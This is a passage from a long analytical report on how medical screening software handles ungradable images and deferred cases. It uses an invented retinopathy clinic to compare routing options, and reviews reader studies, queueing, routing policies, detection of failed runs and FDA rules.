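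In the table, programme sensitivity is the share of all 1,000 diseased patients who get a referral, and programme specificity is the share of all 9,000 healthy patients who do not get one.

| Route for the 2,000 | Cleared without a human | Human readings | Referrals | Missed cases | Programme sensitivity | Programme specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default referral | 6,560 | 0 | 3,440 | 80 | 92.0% | 72.0% |
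| One retake, then referral | 7,380 | 0 | 2,620 | 90 | 91.0% | 81.0% |
| Human reading, then referral | 6,560 | 2,000 | 2,046 | 97 | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| No result treated as normal | 8,560 | 0 | 1,440 | 280 | 72.0% | 92.0% |

The least safe route appears the most autonomous. It clears the most patients without a human, needs no readings, makes the fewest referrals and has the highest specificity, so a buyer who considered only workload would choose it. Its apparent autonomy also increases as the software fails to grade more photographs. The route would clear 83% of patients if 4% of photographs were ungradable, 89% if 40% were, and 100% if all were.

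Among the other three, default referral misses the fewest cases. Compared with human reading, it finds 17 more people with disease but sends 1,377 more healthy people to the specialist, or 81 for each extra case. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of whether that ratio is reasonable. It simulated 30 years of eye screening for 251,535 people in China, with the same software at 1,100 settings. The most cost-effective setting had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the most accurate one. At a prevalence of 8%, switching from the most accurate setting to the most cost-effective one added about 28 false referrals for each extra case found. By that standard 81 looks high, although the acceptable number would differ in a country where examinations cost more, or where a missed patient waits longer for the next screening.

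The retake figures depend on what the retake involves. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision summary for that system, lists how many attempts the trial's participants needed. About 24% of those whose first photographs failed succeeded on the second attempt, without pupil-widening drops. About 83% of those who went on to have drops succeeded on the first attempt afterwards. If 24% of retakes succeeded in the invented clinic, it would make 3,046 referrals and miss 85 cases. If 83% succeeded, it would make 2,079 referrals and miss 97 cases, almost the same as with human reading but without the 2,000 readings.

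A clinic can also combine routes by sending the reader only the 1,000 patients whose retake failed. If the reader can still interpret 85% of them, referrals fall to 1,923, with about 99 missed cases. The software clears 7,380 patients, as many as on the retake route, and the reader has half as much work. The 85% is optimistic, because photographs that fail twice are probably harder to read.

### Whether default referral counts as autonomous

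Under the default-referral route, no human looks at any photograph, so the service's manager could truthfully call it fully automated. But the software has produced no finding about the eyes of 2,000 patients, and a specialist will diagnose them.

The American Medical Association's billing guidance, *CPT Appendix S* (revised in May 2026), supports the second view. It reserves "autonomous" for software that independently interprets the data and produces a clinically meaningful conclusion. A message about poor image quality is not an interpretation of the data, so the referral that follows comes from the clinic's rule. The FDA summary supports the other view, because it includes a warning that staff should always immediately retest or refer a patient with no result. Default referral was therefore part of the product's instructions when it reached the market, and a manufacturer could fairly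 describe it as designed behaviour.

The answer changes the headline figure by up to 34 percentage points:

| What the figure counts | Default referral | One retake | Human reading | No result treated as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients cleared or referred with no human judgement | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Patients for whom the software gave a disease result | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
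| Patients cleared without a human | 65.6% | 73.8% | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| Patients cleared by a negative software result | 65.6% | 73.8% | 65.6% | 65.6% |

The first row adds the two parts of effective autonomy together. This total helps in deciding how many human readers to hire, but it is useful for little else because it is the same for the safest and most dangerous routes. Under the definition given earlier, default referrals count toward the referral part. This does no harm as long as the two parts are reported separately, as 65.6% for clearance and 34.4% for referral. Anyone who sees 34.4% beside a disease prevalence of 10% will ask where so many referrals come from.

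Separating the parts does not show the problem with the fourth route, which still has the highest clearance at 85.6%. Its advantage disappears only in the last row, which counts just the patients whose photographs the software graded as free of disease.

Billing categories cannot replace any of these counts. The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. At the first, a physician or other qualified professional must decide whether to implement or reject each recommendation. At the second, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At the third, the software starts the action itself and continues unless somebody intervenes. If a doctor weighs every recommendation from a first-level product, its effective autonomy is zero, even though it is classified as autonomous for billing.

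### Changing the ungradable rate

If the specialist clinic has room for everyone, the ungradable rate changes the size of the gaps between routes but never the order in which the routes rank. The table gives referrals first and missed cases second, with disease equally common in both groups.

| Ungradable | Default referral | One retake | Human reading | No result treated as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
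| 4% | 2,128 / 96 | 1,964 / 98 | 1,849 / 99 | 1,728 / 136 |
| 20% | 3,440 / 80 | 2,620 / 90 | 2,046 / 97 | 1,440 / 280 |
| 40% | 5,080 / 60 | 3,440 / 80 | 2,292 / 94 | 1,080 / 460 |

At an ungradable rate of 4%, the first three routes barely differ, so a clinic could choose whichever is simplest to run. At 40%, default referral sends half of everyone screened to a specialist. It also misses fewer cases than at 4%, because more patients are seen by specialists, who are assumed to miss nothing, instead of being assessed by software that misses some cases.

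That result depends on unlimited appointments. *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program* describes an American programme where clinicians could read only 67.4% of the photographs, and 54.9% of all referrals were made because at least one eye could not be assessed. In the invented clinic, the share is 58%. If that clinic has only 2,500 appointments, gives them out at random among the people it refers, and never sees the rest, the results change. Default referral puts 3,440 people on the list, 920 of them with disease, and the specialist finds 669 of those 920. Including the 80 diseased patients who were never referred, 331 go undiagnosed, which is more than the 280 missed when every failure is treated as normal. The retake route finds 868 and human reading finds 903.

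With this limit, the ranking of the routes changes with the ungradable rate. Default referral finds the most disease when fewer than about 9% of patients are ungradable, the retake route between 9% and 17%, and human reading above 17%. A sensible clinic would give appointments to patients with positive results first. At an ungradable rate of 20%, this would raise the number of cases that default referral finds from 669 to 826, still 77 fewer than human reading.

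### Changing how much disease the ungradable group contains

Of every 200 diseased patients with ungradable photographs, default referral misses none, a retake misses 10, human reading misses 17 and the fourth route misses all 200. This order is the same at any prevalence in this group, but prevalence can change which route is worth using, because default referral wastes fewer appointments when more of the ungradable patients have the disease.

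This calculation uses the earlier costs of 100 for a missed case, 4 for a false referral and 1 for a human reading, and assumes that a retake costs nothing. For 100 ungradable patients, 10 of whom have disease, default referral costs 90 × 4 = 360. Human reading costs 270, made up of 100 for the readings, 85 for missed disease and about 85 for false referrals. The table repeats the calculation at other prevalences.

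| Disease among ungradable patients | Default referral | One retake | Human reading | No result treated as normal | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 396 | 223 | 202 | 100 | Treat as normal |
| 4% | 384 | 231 | 224 | 400 | Human reading |
| 10% | 360 | 248 | 270 | 1,000 | One retake |
| 30% | 280 | 304 | 421 | 3,000 | Default referral |

The leading route changes at prevalences of about 2%, 5.5% and 26%. The second change is sensitive to the staff time a retake needs. At a prevalence of 10%, retaking the image loses its lead if it takes more than about a fifth of the staff time of a human reading, and widening a patient's pupils could easily take that much.

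Which of these ranges a real clinic falls into depends heavily on how it defines disease. In Sri Lanka, Piyasena and colleagues found more than mild retinopathy in 3.9% of the eyes that were ungradable without drops, which would favour human reading. In the IDx-DR trial, which enrolled extra participants with poorly controlled diabetes, ten of the patients without a software result had disease. That is a prevalence of 26% or 30%, on the edge of the range for default referral, because the FDA summary gives the size of this group as 38 in one place and 33 in another.

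*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in a Tertiary Care Hospital* (Antaki, Hammana and colleagues, 2024) reports an even higher rate of referable disease among patients with inconclusive results. At a Montreal hospital, 8 of these 15 patients had referable disease, compared with 32 of the 100 with a result. But the study counted even mild retinopathy as referable, and none of the eight had the most advanced stages. With 15 patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. A clinic that adopts such a broad definition should also give less weight to a missed case, since a patient with mild retinopathy can usually wait for the next screening.

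### Changing how many referred patients attend

If the same share of patients attends on every route, the order is again the same, but the differences between the first three routes become trivial. At full attendance, the specialist finds 920 diseased patients under default referral and 903 with human reading. At 32.3% attendance, the figures are about 297 and 292, and just over 700 people with disease stay undiagnosed either way. In *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, Channa, Wolf and colleagues (2023) modelled American screening and assumed that 75% of patients attend after a positive AI result. They varied this figure, but their listed inputs don't cover patients who get no result, so the model cannot compare fallback paths.

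The order can reverse if patients without a result are less willing to attend than patients with a positive one. This seems likely, because signs of disease are a better reason to take a day off work than a blurred photograph. Let a be the attendance after a positive result and b the attendance after no result. A diseased patient sent straight to the specialist has a probability of b of reaching a diagnosis. If her photograph is read first, the probability is 0.9 × a, because the reader detects 90% of disease and the patient must then attend. Direct referral is therefore better only if b is more than 90% of a. The same limit applies to a retake, because the software is as accurate as the reader. For a reader who detects 70% of disease, the limit would be 70%.

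*Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) gives real values for a and b. It covers 3,121 eye examinations in Pennsylvania primary care, all with a recommendation to see an eye-care provider. Ophthalmologists, not software, read the photographs. Within 180 days, 37.7% of patients with suspected sight-threatening disease had attended, compared with 28.2% of those without a usable result. The second figure is 75% of the first, well below the limit.

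| Attendance | Default referral | One retake | Human reading | No result treated as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone attends | 920 | 910 | 903 | 720 |
| 32.3% on every route | 297 | 294 | 292 | 233 |
| 37.7% after a positive result, 28.2% after none | 328 | 334 | 338 | 271 |

The bottom row reverses the order of the first three routes, so human reading finds the most disease and default referral the least. The margin is only ten patients, and the evidence for the attendance gap is weak. Patients with an unusable result were not clearly less likely to attend than all those with a usable one (28.2% against 33.0%), and the severity of retinopathy made no clear difference to attendance after Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The study also missed any visits to outside clinics that were not in the health system's records.

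Telephoning patients may matter more than the choice of route. In the same study, about 36% of patients attended if staff had contacted them within 30 days, compared with 22% of those with no recorded contact. Applied to the 920 diseased patients whom default referral sends to the specialist, that difference would mean more than 120 additional diagnoses. Some of it must arise because patients who answer the telephone are more likely to attend anyway, but even a fifth of it would exceed the 17 cases that separate default referral from human reading at full attendance. A clinic can also try to change b directly. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* (Dahlan, Suman and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme in which staff advised patients with indeterminate results to attend as though their photographs had shown severe disease. The paper does not report those patients'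 attendance separately, so it does not show whether the advice worked.

### Figures to ask for

The FDA's conditions for retinal software require sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, and tests of how results vary with the operator and camera. They do not mention the failure rate or what happened to patients who got no result. A failure rate alone would not be enough. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, points out that a deferral rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, and proposes testing the software and its human review path as one system. Nazarov and colleagues similarly note that in breast ultrasound, the share of cases the software keeps means little without the number of errors among them.

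A buyer or regulator who wants to repeat the calculations above for a real service needs the following, as counts of patients:

- everyone who came for testing, and how many had no result after the last permitted attempt, by cause
- how many of those without a result went to a reader, went to a specialist or had no follow-up
- how many patients the service cleared without human judgement, divided into those with a negative software result and those with no result
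- how many it referred without human judgement, divided in the same way
- missed disease as a share of all diseased patients who came, divided into software errors, readers' errors and patients who never attended
- the number of patients without a result who later had a full examination, and how many of them had disease
- attendance after a positive result and after no result, within a stated time
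- human readings and specialist appointments per 1,000 patients tested

A manufacturer can supply most of these from a trial, but attendance depends on the clinic and is unknown until the service opens. Before then, the buyer can ask the manufacturer for the missed-disease figure at two or three assumed levels of attendance. After the first few months, the clinic can replace the assumptions with its own counts.

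## The clinicians who receive the deferred cases

In the invented clinic, the human reader found 90% of the disease in the failed photographs she could interpret, and she read every case without delay. Real readers may miss more disease and take longer to read cases. Deferral changes which cases they see, what they know about the software's output and how many cases are waiting.

### A list with fewer normal cases

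When software closes the clearly normal exams, the exams left for radiologists contain cancer more often. In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues counted 2,881 cancers, only 45 of them in exams the software had tagged as normal. If radiologists had read only the other 199,763 exams, 14.2 per 1,000 would have contained a detected cancer, compared with 6.2 per 1,000 across the whole study. In the Spanish AITIC trial, radiologists actually read only about 36% of exams. They found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so the exams they read must have contained about 20 per 1,000 (7.3 / 0.364), or one in 50.

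Rules that defer uncertain cases can concentrate disease more strongly. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applied three such rules to chest X-rays. In the training images, 3.2% showed a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. When the rules deferred a tenth of all test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If the condition was as common in the test images as in training, it appeared in 12% to 16% of the images sent to the reader.

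The images may also be worse. When a specialist reads only the photographs the software rejected, as at Stanford, almost all of them are flawed.

### How the share of disease affects detection

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

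Radiologists show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the exams in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that chance could explain. The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so prevalence may not account for the whole change.

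The trade-off was much steeper in a Swedish study. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared the original screening decisions on 758 mammograms with those of three radiologists who read the same mammograms as a single list. The three radiologists did not know that half the women had cancer.

| | Original screening | List with 50% cancer |
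|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 379 | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. But these were different radiologists, they had no earlier images for comparison, and a false alarm would not harm a real woman.

We can't learn much from either study about a rise in prevalence from 0.7% to 2%, which is roughly what AITIC's rule produces. If the reader's miss rate fell as steeply as it did between 1% and 10% prevalence in the laboratory, it would drop by about 6 percentage points. But Evans and colleagues judged that the cases they inserted, which raised prevalence from 0.3% to 1%, were unlikely to change anyone's behaviour. I expect a small effect in breast screening, with readers finding more cancers and recalling more healthy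 women. The effect could be larger for a list of mostly uncertain cases.

Accuracy on a category can instead fall as that category becomes more common. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, using images that a deferral rule had deferred. Participants correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up 10% of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up 90%. Accuracy on galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they were in the majority.

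Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers, as students do in a multiple-choice test. In a clinic where most deferred patients had disease, the same habit would lead readers to clear too many of them. The mammogram studies are a better guide to what radiologists do, since the galaxy sorters were not experts and got no feedback. Still, telling readers roughly how much disease to expect in the list is easy and removes one source of wrong guesses.

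### When the software's doubts are also the reader's

The best evidence on how people handle deferred cases specifically comes from wildlife photography. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could tell whether an animal was present in pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on a general set of these pictures. The researchers showed 198 people 80 pictures that the software had deferred, chosen so that the software's best guess was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four messages. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

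| Message with the picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |
| The AI's prediction only | about 56.5% |

People were more accurate when they knew that the software had deferred, perhaps because they looked harder at a picture they expected to be difficult. Seeing the software's prediction made them less accurate. On pictures that the software got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1.

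The results when people saw no prediction are more worrying for deferral. People were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the software would have got right, but on only 50.5% of those it would have got wrong. The same pictures were hard for both, so deferral passed the software's errors to people who were poorly placed to correct them. The participants were not radiologists, and the balanced selection made the set unusually hard. But a clinic that knows only its readers' accuracy on ordinary cases cannot assume that they will do as well on deferred ones.

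A prediction can mislead specialists too. When the Swedish radiologists read their list again with AI support, they found 284 cancers instead of 307, although they recalled far fewer healthy women. Nearly all the assessments they changed went from suspicious to normal. They took 13 seconds per exam instead of 21.

### What clinicians make of an abstention

Tests of deferral that use past records usually assume that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, using the records of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three, and each condition has its own standard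 treatment.

Every clinician treated nine patients on paper, the first three without AI and the other six with it. One group saw all the software's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed "the model defers to you" in their place. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message expressed no opinion. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group got no prediction, or would have got none.

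| | No AI | Prediction shown, usually wrong | Prediction withheld, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 11 more untreated than they had without AI. Some may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Others may have concentrated on the conditions that still had a prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might have contributed, but it would have to have increased only one kind of error.

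Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests practice could help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare the two groups.

The result applies most directly to software that reports several findings and withholds some of them, such as a chest X-ray system. A reader who receives a retinal photograph with no findings is closer to Bondi and colleagues' participants. But an error of this size would matter for retinal photographs too. If the reader in the invented clinic missed 21% of the 170 diseased patients instead of 10%, she would miss 36 instead of 17. The human-reading route would then miss 116 cases in total, compared with 80 under default referral.

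A more detailed message might work better than a bare refusal. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammography study presented in December at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The software labels each exam as a reliable positive prediction, a reliable negative prediction or uncertain. For uncertain exams, it suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. Average sensitivity was 95% with this framework (93% in the article's summary line), 73.3% with ordinary AI support and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

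These gains are large, but they come from an artificial set of exams. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women whom radiologists called normal were free of cancer, which implies that about half of all the women in the test had it. In ordinary screening, over 99% of the women called normal would be free of cancer. The reported sensitivity also combines all three zones, so the gain may come from the reliable predictions, and radiologists may have done no better on the uncertain exams. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says the framework needs larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations.

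The software's output can also count towards the decision without the radiologist having to weigh it. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a retrospective study, evaluated combining the radiologist's and the software's decisions on uncertain exams. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% without AI to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. If "combined" means recalling a woman when either the radiologist or the software flags her exam, combining decisions can only add recalls, so the higher specificity must come from AI help elsewhere in the process.

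### Readers who change during the day

Deferral rules that compare the software with the reader normally use one figure for the reader's skill. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 mammogram readers whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore built a rule that also uses the time and, where available, whether the reader's recent answers were correct. When the reader's accuracy drops, the software defers fewer cases to her.

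They tested it first on small everyday photographs, with simulated readers whose accuracy changed as three real annotators' accuracy had. It raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over a rule that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who tires over each working day and recovers less towards the end of the week. The chance that an image with a given finding scores higher than one without it rose from 0.792 to 0.837, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real department would probably be smaller. They have not tested the rule with working clinicians.

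Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of the day. In the photograph test, removing all feedback on the reader's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A clinic might therefore get much of the gain by scheduling deferred cases early in a session, without keeping a running record of each reader's mistakes, which Mou and colleagues warn an employer could misuse. Scheduling also avoids a problem with the adaptive rule, under which patients are more likely to get a result that no human has checked if their case arrives when the reader is tired. The system's effective autonomy would then vary with the time of day.

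### When the queue fills

Suppose a reader can handle 100 cases a day. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, she reads them in order, and reading times vary widely around their average. If the average number of arrivals per day is *a*, the average time from arrival to result is 1 / (100 − *a*) days. The table assumes an eight-hour day.

| Deferred cases per day | Average time to a result | Average number of cases in hand |
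|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 90 | 48 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 96 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 8 hours | 99 |

Going from 80 to 95 cases a day adds 19% to her work and makes patients wait four times as long. A 96-minute wait is harmless for retinopathy unless the patient is in the clinic hoping for a same-day answer. At 105 cases a day, the average wait never stabilizes, because the backlog grows by five cases a day and reaches a full day's work after four working weeks.

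A small change in the software's behaviour can cause this. In a service that tests 800 people a day, 80 deferred cases are 10% of patients and 95 are just under 12%. When Nazarov and colleagues applied their ultrasound threshold to a different machine, the deferred share fell by 2.5 to 5.9 percentage points. A rise of the same size from 10% would give this reader 100 to 127 cases a day.

Her capacity may also be lower than the manager thinks. The PRAIM timings work out to about 50 seconds for an average exam and 67 seconds for one not tagged as normal. A reader who can read 100 average exams in a day could read only about 75 that were not tagged as normal, so 80 deferred cases would be too many.

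More readers would solve the problem, but they are scarce. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, and notes that the number of trainees has not kept pace with imaging. If two clinics have the same difficulty, sharing a queue helps. Two readers who take 190 cases a day from one queue would cut the average time from 96 minutes to about 49, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Staff can also send the overflow to specialists, but this moves the queue to another department. Letting readers see the software's prediction to save time brings back the errors that deferral was meant to avoid.

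The easiest remedy is to loosen the threshold so that the software clears more patients itself. Getting from 95 deferred cases a day back to 80 means clearing another 15. If these patients have a risk of between 1% and 2%, about one a week will go home with disease that no clinician has looked for. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* reports this trade-off for 2,652 past exams that software scored from 1 to 10. Clearing exams with scores of 1 and 2 would have cut the reading by 17% and missed 1% of the exams with cancer. Clearing everything up to 5 would have cut the reading by 47% and missed 7%.

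A looser threshold can be justified. Under the two-threshold rule, the software should clear more patients when human time becomes scarcer. Bondi and colleagues capped the share of deferred pictures from the start and chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy within that cap. They settled on 1%, which left a conservation team about 1,000 pictures a month to check instead of 109,000. The danger is that a busy department will loosen the threshold to get through a bad week and never tighten it again. The shorter queue will look like an improvement, even though the software is clearing a larger share of patients without human review.

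### Whether the human is a safeguard

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators rely too heavily on clinicians to catch the mistakes of medical AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his reasons. Many clinicians know too little about how these systems fail, they tend to trust an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it, and they have too little time to check each one. Small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to test the software themselves, so the task is left to clinicians.

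Deferral avoids some of these problems. A reader who receives a deferred case knows that the decision is hers, and if the service hides the prediction, she can't agree with it too readily. She also has fewer cases to review than someone who must supervise every output. Price recommends, as a short-term measure, that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear and limited roles, and deciding a deferred case is such a role. The respiratory-failure study offers modest support for deferral, since clinicians did somewhat better when the software withheld its errors than when it displayed them.

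However, that study also found more undertreatment than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues object to treating deferral as a safety mechanism by default, as some recent writing on clinical AI does. Price's point about knowledge also still applies, in a different form. The reader no longer needs to understand the software, but she has to be good at the very cases it could not resolve. The participants in Bondi and colleagues' experiment were not good at those cases. Price's point about time applies whenever the queue is full.

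Deferral does not protect against errors the software is confident about, because no reader receives those cases. In the breast ultrasound study, the software made such errors on 46 of 265 cancers. For those patients, Price's longer-term proposal is more relevant than any improvement in how readers handle their lists. He wants developers to test software as an independent tool, with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of its results once it is in use.

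## Writing the routing policy and monitoring it in use

The *routing policy* is the set of written rules for which outputs the system withholds and where each patient without a result goes next. Managers usually choose these fallback paths in a planning meeting, but a nurse has to follow them while seeing one patient with others waiting.

### What the policy has to state

Each kind of indeterminate output needs a fallback path, a limit on retakes, a person responsible and a deadline. The table gives an example, with invented deadlines, for a family practice that has retinal software, a remote grader and an agreement with an eye clinic.

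| Output | Retakes | Fallback path | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungradable, patient can have pupil drops | One without drops, two with | Eye examination | Nurse | Four weeks |
| Ungradable, patient cannot have drops | One | Remote grader, then eye examination if still unreadable | Grader | Two working days for the reading |
| Abstention | None | Remote grader | Grader | Two working days |
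| Borderline score | None | Early repeat screening | Recall clerk | Six months |
| Patient outside the intended use | None | Screening by human readers | Nurse | Booked the same day |
| Software failure, or no reply in 15 minutes | One rerun of the same photographs | Remote grader | Practice manager | Two working days |
| Any of these with a sudden change in vision | None | Urgent eye examination | Doctor | Same day |

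A clinic can use trial data to set its limit on retakes. In the IDx-DR trial, 65 of every 100 participants who got a result needed no retake, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary. Another 8 or 9 succeeded on the first retake and 3 on the second. The operator then used drops, and 20 more succeeded on the next attempt, 3 on the one after and fewer than 1 on the last. A clinic that skipped the second retake without drops and the third attempt with them would probably lose less than 1% of its results, because most patients who would have succeeded on that second retake would still get a result with drops.

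The product's label states that patients who still have no result after drops may have sight-threatening disease or a cataract, and that an eye-care provider should see them. A remote reading of the same photographs would not clearly satisfy that instruction, so the table lists an examination as their next step. For other patients without a result, the label allows either a retest or a referral.

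A deadline needs a rule for what happens if it is missed. If the grader has not reported within two working days, the practice manager could book an eye examination. Responsibility also has to pass from one person to the next without a gap. The nurse should keep the case until the grader confirms receipt, because otherwise nobody is responsible for a photograph that gets lost between them.

Patients need to hear that they have no result and that this does not mean their eyes are healthy. They also need to know the date of the next step, what number to call if they hear nothing, and which symptoms should bring them back sooner. Some patients in West Virginia found only the word "ungradable" in their online records, with none of this information.

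The policy should state the software version and thresholds in use and name the person who may change them. That person should not be the one who manages the reading queue. Any threshold loosened to clear a backlog should return to its old value on a fixed date.

### A failed run that looks like a normal result

Some software produces a visible result only when it finds something. A triage tool for head scans, for example, may move a scan to the top of the radiologist's list if it detects bleeding and otherwise do nothing. Nothing happens either if a scan never reaches the tool, so the radiologist cannot tell that scan from one in which the tool detected no bleeding.

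Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 head scans, 100 of which show bleeding. Its AI tool for detecting bleeding has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, but a network fault stops 30 scans from reaching it. About one in 170 of the scans that the tool processed and did not flag shows bleeding, compared with one in ten of the 30 it never received. Both groups appear unflagged in the same list, and a radiologist who has learned that unflagged scans are usually normal may leave the 30 until last.

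In triage, a missing flag mainly causes delay, because somebody eventually reads every scan. The harm is much greater if a service treats a missing flag as a normal result. The coding error in the Aberdeen screening study kept 4,992 women's images from the AI, but radiologists read them anyway. If the service had reported every unflagged exam as normal, and cancer had been as common as standard reading found in AITIC, about 31 women with cancer would have received a normal result without anyone looking at their images.

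It is hard to say how common such failures are, partly because researchers combine them with other missing results. The FDA summary for IDx-DR puts participants with an "insufficient quality" result and those with a missing output in one group of 33, so the number of failed runs is unknown even for this carefully documented trial.

Three checks catch most failed runs:

- The service clears a patient only when it holds an explicit negative result for that examination. IDx-DR reports "insufficient quality" as a separate output, and so does its competitor AEYE-DS, according to Innolitics. No message at all then counts as a failure.
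- At the end of each session, staff compare the list of patients photographed with the list of results. The first list must come from the camera or the appointment book. The software's own log is no use for this, because an image that never arrived leaves no entry in it.
- Each morning, staff send a known normal image and a known abnormal one through the whole system, from the camera's computer to the patient record.

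The morning test quickly reveals a complete outage but not an occasional fault. If 3% of runs fail at random, running one test image a day will take about 33 days on average to detect the fault, while the end-of-session comparison finds the affected patients the same day. Urgent scans can't wait until the end of the session, so the system also needs a timer that alerts someone when no result has come back within a few minutes.

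### What American rules ask for

The federal rule for retinal diagnostic software, published on eCFR, requires manufacturers to document how they manage component failures that could lead to incorrect patient reports. They must also provide training in taking good photographs, test whether that training works, and warn users about factors that affect image quality. The rule sets no minimum for how often operators must get usable photographs, but IDx-DR's maker set its own target of at least 80% of patients for newly trained operators. A separate rule, FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), requires labels for software that marks suspicious areas on scans to describe situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality in certain groups of patients.

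These duties fall on the manufacturer and mostly apply before sale. None of them requires a clinic to write a routing policy or count its failures.

Software that interprets images remains a regulated device under the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance treats some diagnostic recommendations more leniently, but not tools that analyse the underlying image.

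The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can agree on future changes with the agency in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change within such a plan needs no further application if the device stays safe and effective. If a plan covered the image-quality check, an update could alter the share of rejected photographs without a new review. A clinic can require in the purchase contract that the manufacturer announce any such change.

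Broader guidance on monitoring is less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that covers a device's whole life. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority tiers. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). The agency proposed two scales for judging risk, one for how independently a device acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do, as described in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). Neither scale covers how often a device gives no output. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), the FDA has also contracted for a system to track AI devices in use, having authorised more than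 1,600 of them with no central means of following their performance.

### Whether anyone pays for an ungradable examination

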